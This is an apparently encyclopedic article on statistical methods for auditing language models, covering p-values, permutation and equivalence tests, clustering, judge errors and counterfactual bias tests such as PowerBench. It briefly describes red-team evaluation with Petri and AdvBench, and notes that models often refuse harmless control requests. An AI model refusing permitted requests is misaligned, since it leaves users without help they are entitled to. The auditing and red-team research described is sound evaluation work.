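# Statistical hypothesis testing for auditing the behaviour and provenance of language models

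## What a statistical audit of a language model is

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A statistical audit draws conclusions about a model from samples, with a stated limit on how often it raises a false alarm. The auditor may be the developer, a firm the developer hires, a regulator, a journalist or an academic. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the work of all these auditors as evaluating a system against criteria set beforehand. Typical questions are whether a hiring assistant treats applicants differently according to their names, whether the model behind a paid service has changed, whether a model wrote a certain essay, whether a company built its model from a competitor's, and whether a developer trained a model on a publisher's archive.

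Language models are hard to audit because they answer partly at random. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%. Two answers from the unchanged model will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. So an auditor who asks once before a software update and once after it, and gets "yes" and then "no", has learned almost nothing about whether the update changed the model. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each answer is a single draw, so an audit should compare whole distributions of answers.

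### How a model produces an answer

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, define a language model as a mapping from the tokens so far to a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws the next token from that list, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $L$ tokens:

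$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people use the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token or a text. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Audits need samples because nobody can list the full distribution of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the number of possible answers is that figure raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens.

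A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. At $T = 1$ the program uses the learned distribution unchanged. If the only two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. As $T$ goes to 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

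Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably remove the randomness from a model's output. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) cautions that output at temperature 0 is deterministic only in theory, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found in experiments that the token probabilities themselves vary with numerical nondeterminism on several kinds of processor. A worse problem, raised by Gao and colleagues, is that at temperature 0 the auditor checks only the most likely token at each step, while many users sample from the rest of the distribution too. A model could therefore change a good deal without its most likely tokens changing.

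### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access to a model limits which statistics they can compute. With text-only access, also called black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read responses. Some providers also return log-probabilities. If a model gives a particular answer one time in a thousand, an auditor needs many thousands of responses to estimate that rate by counting, but a log-probability gives it directly. An auditor with access to the weights, the numerical parameters set during training, can run the model to get both responses and log-probabilities.

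Access to training data is separate from these levels of access to the model. A publisher may know exactly which documents it suspects a developer of using, but see only the model's text output. Cen and Alur consider training data alone to be poor evidence of behaviour, since the same data can lead to many different models. They conclude that a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the system that people will actually use. Earlier that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued for much more than black-box access, on the grounds that the weights let an auditor mount stronger attacks and train the model further, and that the developer's documentation helps an auditor target the evaluation. This disagreement matters less than it might seem for statistical testing, because an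 auditor can test some questions, such as whether a service has changed, using only its text output.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an auditor asks a service the same yes-or-no question 20 times on Monday and 20 times on Friday, each time in a fresh conversation. The service answers yes 14 times on Monday and 8 times on Friday. The auditor wants to know whether the model has changed.

The null hypothesis is the default explanation that an auditor uses a test to try to reject, here that the answers on both days come from the same distribution. The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ. A test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution is called a two-sample test. The test statistic is a number that the auditor computes from the data and expects to be large if the null hypothesis is false. Here the auditor can use the difference between the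 two counts, which is 6. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is about 0.11, as calculated below.

Before collecting any data, the auditor also fixes the level, alpha, which is the highest false alarm rate the test's design allows. A common choice is 0.05. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below alpha, so here the auditor does not reject it. With samples this small, chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the fall from 70% to 40% about one time in nine, even though a fall of that size would alarm most people.

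Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the model's true rate of yes answers had dropped from 70% to 40%, this test would have had well under a 50% chance of detecting the drop.

The calculation assumes that the model is unchanged, so the p-value of 0.11 cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of this kind. A small p-value does not necessarily mean a large effect, since even a trivial difference will produce one with enough samples. It is also a mistake to treat a large p-value as evidence that there is no difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial services that claim to serve well-known commercial models, used a two-sample test on their outputs and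 explicitly warns that passing it does not certify that a service is faithfully serving the model it claims to.

Greenland and colleagues also point out that the p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including assumptions about the auditor's own conduct, which auditors tend to forget. It may be small because the model changed, because the auditor ran a dozen analyses and reported the most striking, or because the service stored its first answer and returned it 19 more times, so that the 20 answers were really one draw. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of statistical results in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology.

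Some audit questions are about how much rather than whether. An estimate is a number computed from data to approximate a stated quantity, the estimand. Monday's 14 yeses in 20 give an estimate of 70% for the model's true rate of yeses. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the estimate, here roughly 48% to 85% by Wilson's formula, one of several in use. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many valid uses will produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. One can also read the interval as the set of values that a test at level 0.05 would not reject.

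### Where the null distribution comes from

To compute a p-value, an auditor needs a test statistic and the distribution that statistic would have if the null hypothesis were true. This null distribution is harder to obtain than the statistic, and the soundness of an audit depends largely on how the auditor obtained it.

Sometimes a known formula supplies the null distribution. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether a suspect model descends from a model whose training order is on record. Language models retain later training examples somewhat better than earlier ones, so the test statistic is the rank correlation between the suspect's log-probabilities for the training examples and the order in which they appeared. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect is independent of that training run, the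 correlation should be near zero, and the t-distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom (for $n$ examples) converts it to a p-value. The formula takes almost no computation and can yield extremely small p-values, but they are valid only if the data was shuffled.

If the null hypothesis holds, the day an answer arrived is irrelevant and the 40 Monday and Friday answers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. The auditor can therefore run a permutation test, repeatedly splitting the answers at random into two groups of 20 and recomputing the gap. Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether changing a prompt alters a model's answers, and they shuffle the answers themselves. Shuffling similarity scores between pairs of answers would be a mistake, because the scores are correlated. Gao and colleagues test whether a commercial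 service is running the model it advertises. They have a reference model, a trusted copy that they can sample freely, so they can also simulate the null hypothesis directly by drawing both samples from the copy.

Exchangeability fails when answers depend on what came before. Xie (2026) observes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that long conversations, document retrieval and tool use create histories for which exchangeability is hard to justify. The auditor in the example therefore opened a fresh conversation for each question.

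An auditor who plans ahead can use a secret random key to supply the randomness that a test needs. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news site that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later the site compares the log-probability that a model assigns to the true number with those of the rest of the billion possible numbers. If the developer never trained on the article, and nothing else in the training data depends on the number, the true number is no more likely to rank highly than any other. The chance that it ranks in the top thousand is then at most one in a million. Watermarks use the same idea. The generating program uses a secret key to bias its choice of tokens, and text written without the key is independent of it. Because the key is chosen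 at random, the null distribution is known without modelling how the language model works. However, the method can't be applied to text that was already published without a key.

The remaining source is control models, which the auditor believes to be innocent and on which the auditor computes the same statistic. A suspect that resembles the original more closely than ten unrelated models do may seem to be derived from it, but this result depends on which ten the auditor picked. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than a model and its real derivative do. If the ten controls were trained on very different data, the auditor could therefore mistake an independent model for a derivative. Control documents have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing suspect documents with ones published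 after the model's training, because newer documents differ in dates and topics anyway. The ideal comparison is with the same model retrained many times without the suspect ingredient, but no outsider can do this for a large commercial model. Controls are the weakest of these sources. They can justify suspicion, but an error rate derived from them is only as reliable as the assumption that an innocent suspect would be exchangeable with the controls, which auditors can seldom check.

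### The rank p-value

With $n$ shuffles, the p-value of a permutation test comes from counting:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one}\}}{n + 1}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is one of $n + 1$ exchangeable values. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so the chance that it falls in the top $j$ is $j/(n+1)$. If the observed value is larger than those from all 99 shuffles, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$, which is the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles can give. If 10 of the 99 shuffles of the Monday and Friday answers give a gap of 6 or more, then $p = 11/100 = 0.11$. Counting all of the roughly 138 billion ways to split the 40 answers into two piles of 20 gives nearly the same p-value, 0.111.

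People often leave out the 1 and divide the count by $n$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 20 shuffles and a nominal level of 0.05, this raises the real rate of false alarms to 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests. In the paper's genetic example, 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those zeros. An auditor who screens thousands of prompts would have the same problem.

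Even with the 1 added, a permutation test can produce only certain evenly spaced p-values, and *permApprox* (2026) deals with cases where the spacing is too coarse to be useful. More shuffles make the spacing finer only up to a point. Three answers on each side allow just 20 different splits, so counting all of them can never give a p-value below 0.05. Even when there are enough splits, a p-value of one in a hundred million, which Kuditipudi and colleagues reach by formula, would take about a hundred million shuffles.

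The rank p-value is also valid only if the auditor decided beforehand how much data to collect. An auditor who recomputes a p-value after each new answer, and stops once it falls below 0.05, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). An e-process allows repeated checking. It is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whenever the auditor stops. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at odds that do not favour him. The auditor can check the value at any time and reject the null hypothesis once it reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for a level of 0.05, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below alpha.

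### The audit questions

The table gives the usual access for each question. The last row calls for an estimate, so it has no null hypothesis to reject.

| Question | Access needed | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers biased? | Text | Changing the attribute in question, such as a name, leaves the distribution of answers the same |
| Has the model changed? | Text from before and after | Both sets of answers come from the same distribution |
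| Which model is a service running? | Text, plus samples from a reference model | The service and the reference model have the same distribution of answers |
| Does a text carry a watermark? | The text and the key | The text is independent of the key |
| Did a model write a text that has no watermark? | The text, often with log-probabilities from a reference model | A human wrote the text |
| Does one model derive from another? | Log-probabilities or text from the suspect with the original's training order, or the weights of both | The suspect is independent of the original's training run |
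| Did the developer train on given documents? | The documents, and usually log-probabilities | The developer trained the model without them |
| How much did part of the training data change the outputs? | Training data, with the means to retrain or the weights | None: the result is an estimate with a confidence interval |

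## Choosing the hypothesis, the unit of analysis and the sample size

Before collecting data, an auditor has to decide which hypothesis to test, what counts as one observation and how many observations to collect. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix later, because a larger sample doesn't help if the auditor tests the wrong hypothesis or counts the same observation many times.

### Difference or equivalence

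The Monday and Friday test was meant to detect a difference, but auditors often want to show that there is none, for example that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. Failing to reject the null hypothesis of no difference can't show this, because a test with too little data will fail to reject it even when there is a difference. A permutation test at a level of 0.01 with three answers on each side, for instance, can never reject the null hypothesis, even if the provider has replaced the model with a different one.

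An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The auditor first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference $d$ is at least that large in one direction or the other. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), splits this into two null hypotheses:

$$H_{01}: d \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_{02}: d \ge \delta$$

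The auditor declares equivalence only after rejecting two null hypotheses, that the difference is at most $-\delta$ and that it is at least $\delta$. At a significance level of 0.05, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes equivalence harder to establish.

The margin needs a justification from outside the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points to compare eight similar models, because a gap of 30 to 48 points separates them from the next group.

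A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested 12 models for equivalence and found that the accuracy of each was equivalent in the two languages within a margin of 10 points. For four of them, a test for a difference was also significant, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points.

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, applied equivalence testing at British Columbia's cancer registry. The registry's models decide whether a pathology report describes a tumour that the registry must record. Experts classified the same reports without seeing the models' decisions. With an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, an assumed expert accuracy of 98%, a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 97.5%,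 the formula they used gave a required sample size of 1,506 reports.

Their null hypothesis is that the models and the experts differ by at least 2 points. This is the correct choice because the models then pass only if the evidence shows that they are close to the experts. However, they wrongly word the hypothesis in terms of a "statistically significantly different performance". Significance is a property of a sample, and a hypothesis should be about the true accuracies.

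Gondara and colleagues also misread their first result. The deployed model was only 85% accurate on reportable tumours, against 98% in earlier testing. They write that they failed to reject the null hypothesis and therefore concluded that the model differed from the experts. But failing to reject the hypothesis that the two differ by at least 2 points doesn't prove that they do. Their conclusion is justified only because they also report that the confidence interval for the difference lay entirely outside the margin. They then replaced the training data and the model, and in a second audit the interval lay inside the margin.

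An equivalence design doesn't generally need a smaller sample, although that was one of their reasons for choosing it. At a level of 0.05 and a power of 80%, ruling out a gap of a given size when the true difference is zero takes about 9% more data than detecting a gap of that size. The margin matters much more, because halving it quadruples the required sample.

Their formula also treats the experts' and the models' decisions as two independent samples, although both read the same reports. When two systems answer the same items, the sample size depends on how often they disagree item by item. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. They disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, but the disagreements nearly cancelled, so their accuracies were only 0.58 points apart. Singh calculates that showing equivalence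 within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems, but this is too few. Equivalence requires two one-sided tests to succeed, and if the models are truly equal, each succeeds 80% of the time at that sample size but both succeed only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% for both would take about 3,780 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

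### What counts as one observation

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an equivalence test based on three runs of a benchmark, although each run contained 5,000 problems. It acknowledges that the runs differ only through server randomness and that comparing results problem by problem would have been a stronger design. Auditors more often make the opposite mistake and count too many observations.

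Whether repeated answers to one prompt are independent depends on the claim being tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's distribution for that prompt. That was enough for the Monday and Friday test, which concerned a single question. But if the auditor wants to know how often a model refuses medical questions in general, a hundred answers to one question provide a lot of information about that question and very little about the others. Treating them as a hundred independent observations is called pseudo-replication.

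The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how serious the problem is. It is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between prompts. If the model refuses every prompt with the same probability, $\rho = 0$. If it always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest, $\rho = 1$ and repeating a prompt adds nothing. With $m$ answers to each prompt, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent answers by a factor known as the design effect:

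$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. Each prompt contributes the equivalent of at most $1/\rho$ independent answers, however large $m$ becomes.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models mention individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt were correlated ($\rho = 0.258$), which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent but acknowledged that they were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses. Its confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide, though its main findings held in a reanalysis by prompt.

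Prompts can come in clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems that other researchers had generated from templates by varying the details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that the turns of a single conversation also form a cluster.

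*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is the largest example. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences whose wording already determined the correct label, and measured whether the name shifted the model's choice. Sixteen models, three languages, four prompt formats and about a thousand sentences per task produced about 1.9 billion data points. With that many, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so they averaged the scores for each name before testing. This left 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. A comparison of left-wing and right-wing politicians therefore rests on at most 984 observations instead of 784 million. Averaging removes by far the largest dependence, which is between scores for the same name, though politicians from one party may still resemble each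 other.

The design effect can mislead when an auditor gives two models the same prompts, because a hard prompt is hard for both and its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* points out that widening the intervals for clustering would correct in the wrong direction, so it compares models by shuffling outcomes within each prompt. Paired tests of bias use the same idea.

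### Calculating the sample size

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in a model's refusal rate from 10% to 15%, at a level of 0.05 and with a power of 0.8. For two groups of independent answers, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $1 - \beta$ is the power and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. Here the two values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

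$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

If the auditor collects 10 answers to each prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and each group needs about 3,750 answers from 375 prompts. With 100 answers per prompt, each group would need over 34,000 answers and still about 345 prompts. With one answer per prompt, it would need 680 prompts and 680 answers. An auditor who can easily write more prompts should therefore do that before repeating old ones. Repeats are more useful when the auditor wants a separate verdict on each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%.

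The auditor can estimate the formula's $\rho$ from a pilot or from earlier audits. Qiu tested this by using pilot data on 15 questions to predict how much the standard deviation would grow if the maths problems were concentrated on ten templates. Over 20 ways of splitting the data, the median predicted increase was a factor of 3.49 and the median measured on other questions was 3.52, though single predictions missed by up to 16%. For more complicated designs, the auditor can generate artificial data with the assumed effect and the assumed variation between prompts, run the planned analysis on it, and repeat this many times to count how often the test rejects. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the US standards agency NIST recommends this kind of simulation for evaluations whose observations depend on one another.

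The auditor also has to keep to the planned sample size. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that stopping when the data look good can invalidate the guarantee of a confidence interval, just as it can for a p-value.

Sometimes the auditor cannot obtain a large enough sample. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) examines this problem for a common test of bias, in which a simple classifier predicts a demographic attribute from a model's internal activations. If the fraction of texts that mention the attribute is below a certain threshold, no test of the classifier's output has adequate power. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many texts. When the fraction is below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the audit was underpowered,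 rather than that the model is unbiased.

### Many comparisons

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at level $\alpha = 0.05$, with every null hypothesis true, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below $\alpha$. The auditor sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/k$, the next with $\alpha/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. They reject only the hypotheses before that point. This bound on the chance of a false alarm holds for any dependence between the tests.

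In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third scores the result. Giving the provoking model real program code seemed to reduce harmful compliance (p = 0.0415). But this was one of two comparisons with the same baseline, and correcting for both with Holm's method raised the p-value to 0.083.

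When an auditor screens hundreds of prompts for closer inspection, a few false alarms may be tolerable. The auditor can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values in the same way, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i\alpha/k$, and rejects the first $i$ hypotheses. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300. At 0.05, Holm's method rejects two hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg rejects four. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, which also requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another only in certain positive ways.

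No correction can account for analyses that the auditor tried and didn't report. *From Prompts to Constructs* observes that language models increase the temptation to do this, because trying another prompt, setting or way of parsing answers takes almost no effort. The choice of parser alone can change a result by more than a real effect would. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's output, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis plan in advance.

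### Errors of an automated judge

Auditors often use a second language model to judge whether answers are, for example, harmful or harmless, because human labelling is too slow and expensive. This judge makes mistakes, and repeating its ratings does little to remove them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of the same item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges from seven model families overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

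Prediction-powered inference corrects the cheap labels with a few trusted ones. The auditor has the judge label a large sample of $N$ answers, and has both the judge and people label a separate random sample of $n$. If $f$ is the judge's label and $Y$ the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second is its average error with the sign reversed. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as harmful. In a further sample of 500, it flags 55 and people flag 40, so it overstates the rate by 3 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 9%.

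The benefit of using the judge depends on how often it disagrees with the people. If they disagree on 23 of the 500 answers, the standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 51, with the same totals, it rises to about 1.5 points, and the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) addresses this with a method that learns how much weight to give the judge as the human labels come in. In the paper's simulation, the weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and at zero for one that was right 70% of the time.

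The correction is valid only if the human-labelled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest. To compare two groups, the auditor also needs human labels from both, because otherwise a judge that flags one dialect more readily than another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose an auditor collects $n$ independent answers and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper 95% confidence bound:

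$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean answers put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Medical statisticians have used this bound since 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, is useful evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred answers, but weak evidence about rarer ones. A model that fails once in a thousand answers would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass 77% of the time.

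The bound assumes independent trials and a judge that detects every failure. If the 300 clean answers came from 30 prompts and the model responds the same way each time it gets a given prompt, the auditor has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. If the judge detects only 60% of failures, 300 independent clean answers give a bound of about 1.7%. The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled, not to prompts from attackers who search for the model's weak points.

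### What an alarm is worth

The share of a test's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of true cases among everything tested, as well as on the test's level and power. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models for signs of copying, and 50 of them are copies. A test with a power of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 1% flags, on average, 40 of the copies and 9.5 of the other 950 models, so about 81% of its alarms are correct. With the same power and a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 47.5 models that are not copies, and only about 46% of its alarms would be correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 models were copies, about 29% of the alarms would be correct even at the 1% rate.

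An alarm multiplies the prior odds by the power divided by the false alarm rate. Here the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the multiplier is 80, so the odds after an alarm are about 4.2 to 1. An alarm from a second test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 80 again, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Rerunning the same judge on the same answers would not give independent errors.

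## Testing a model for biased answers

Bias here means a systematic preference that the audit's standard does not justify. A model that gives French and Brazilian users different answers about how to fix a bicycle is probably biased, but different answers about visa rules are justified because nationality matters to the question. The auditor therefore has to choose a standard before choosing a test. The standard may be the model's own answer to an almost identical prompt, the answers that people give, or the answers of other models.

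### The model against itself

A counterfactual prompt pair is two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as an applicant's name or a user's nationality. Auditors can use the pair to test for bias without agreeing on the right answer, as long as they agree that it should be the same for both prompts.

Suppose an auditor writes 400 requests for help, each in a version A and a version B with different nationalities, and sends every version once. The model responds as follows:

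| | Refuses B | Helps with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses A** | 60 | 30 |
| **Helps with A** | 12 | 298 |

In 358 of the pairs the model treated both versions alike, and these pairs give no hint of which version it favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 42, the discordant pairs. If nationality has no effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. With $b = 30$ pairs refused only in version A and $c = 12$ refused only in version B, the statistic is

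$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{42} \approx 7.7$$

The chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom converts this to a p-value of about 0.0055. An exact calculation, which treats the 42 pairs as fair coin tosses, gives 0.008. The refusal rates differ by 18/400, or 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 points:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

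An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 90 refusals in 400 with 72 in 400 as if they came from separate samples. The p-value would be about 0.11, because the large differences in difficulty between requests would obscure the effect of nationality.

The test remains valid when a model's answers are random. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time whatever the nationality, it refuses only version A with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and only version B with the same probability. Random answers therefore add equally to both counts on average, which lowers the power but does not change the false alarm rate. The test does require independent pairs, so 400 requests written from ten templates would not be suitable.

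McNemar's test can miss a bias that changes direction from prompt to prompt. If a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs to the same degree, the two counts that the test compares balance. The auditor can split the prompts by occupation beforehand, or collect many answers to each prompt and test each pair of prompts separately.

#### PowerBench

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) applied this approach to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. It uses 576 requests for help with shifting power. In some, the user would gain power at nobody's expense. In others, someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and in "power grabs" the user would take power from someone else. Another 192 control requests shift no power, but models often refuse them anyway. The researchers varied the nationalities of the user and the affected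 party, replaced the human user with an AI agent, and translated the requests into seven other languages.

Signed bias is $(b-c)/(b+c)$, which runs from −1 to 1. In the worked example it is 18/42, or 0.43. This index leaves out every pair that the model treated alike, so it can be large even when few users would notice any difference. In the comparison of American-aligned and Chinese-aligned countries, the average refusal rates for the two directions never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

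If half the models lean one way and half the other, their average signed bias will be near zero. Martorell and colleagues therefore also use unsigned bias, the absolute value of the index. Even for an unbiased model, chance alone produces an average unsigned bias of about 0.12 with 42 discordant pairs and about 0.25 with 10. After subtracting the chance value, they found an average unsigned bias of 0.14 on the power-shifting requests (95% interval 0.09 to 0.19) and none on the control requests. They also swapped pairs of neutral countries, where they expected no bias, and got −0.004. Such a check is valuable in any audit because it would expose a method that finds bias everywhere.

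The models were more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side. When the user gained nothing, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the party losing power was on the American side. For power grabs, the odds were 12% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When nobody lost power, the models slightly favoured American users. The researchers had expected models to favour their developer's country but found no sign of this.

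The language results needed a permutation test. Even in an unbiased model, one of the eight languages will have the highest refusal rate and another the lowest, so a gap between them is not enough to show bias. The researchers calculated the odds ratio between these two languages for each model and compared it with the ratio after shuffling the languages. The real ratio was 1.5 to 2 times as large, depending on the type of request, and the control requests showed the effect too. However, the languages with the most refusals differed between models, so the eight languages' average refusal rates were within 5 percentage points of one another.

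The clearest effect concerned AI agents. When a model's verdict on a power-shifting request changed because the user was an agent, it shifted towards refusal 71% to 76% of the time. Whether this is a bias depends on the standard used, and Martorell and colleagues accept that someone could defend a reluctance to hand power to AI agents.

Other details that change along with the attribute can also affect the results of a counterfactual pair. Rewriting a request for an AI agent, for example, requires changing other details to keep the story coherent. The China-aligned countries in PowerBench are on average poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the US-aligned ones, so a model that reacted to poverty would seem to react to geopolitics. The results also depend on one automated judge, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 English responses.

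#### Before and after training

McNemar's test also works when the prompt stays the same and the model changes. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to avoid gender bias and then checked whether the training had affected other biases. They used BBQ, a public set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions give enough information to pick out a person, and the correct answer to the rest is "unknown" because they don't. In McNemar's test, $b$ was the number of questions a model got right only after training, and $c$ was the number it got right only before.

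Across all questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. But on questions without enough information to answer, accuracy about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001 in each). In Llama 3.1 8B it also fell for sexual orientation and disability. The disability result is weak evidence, since it only reached p < 0.05 and is one of more than two dozen comparisons.

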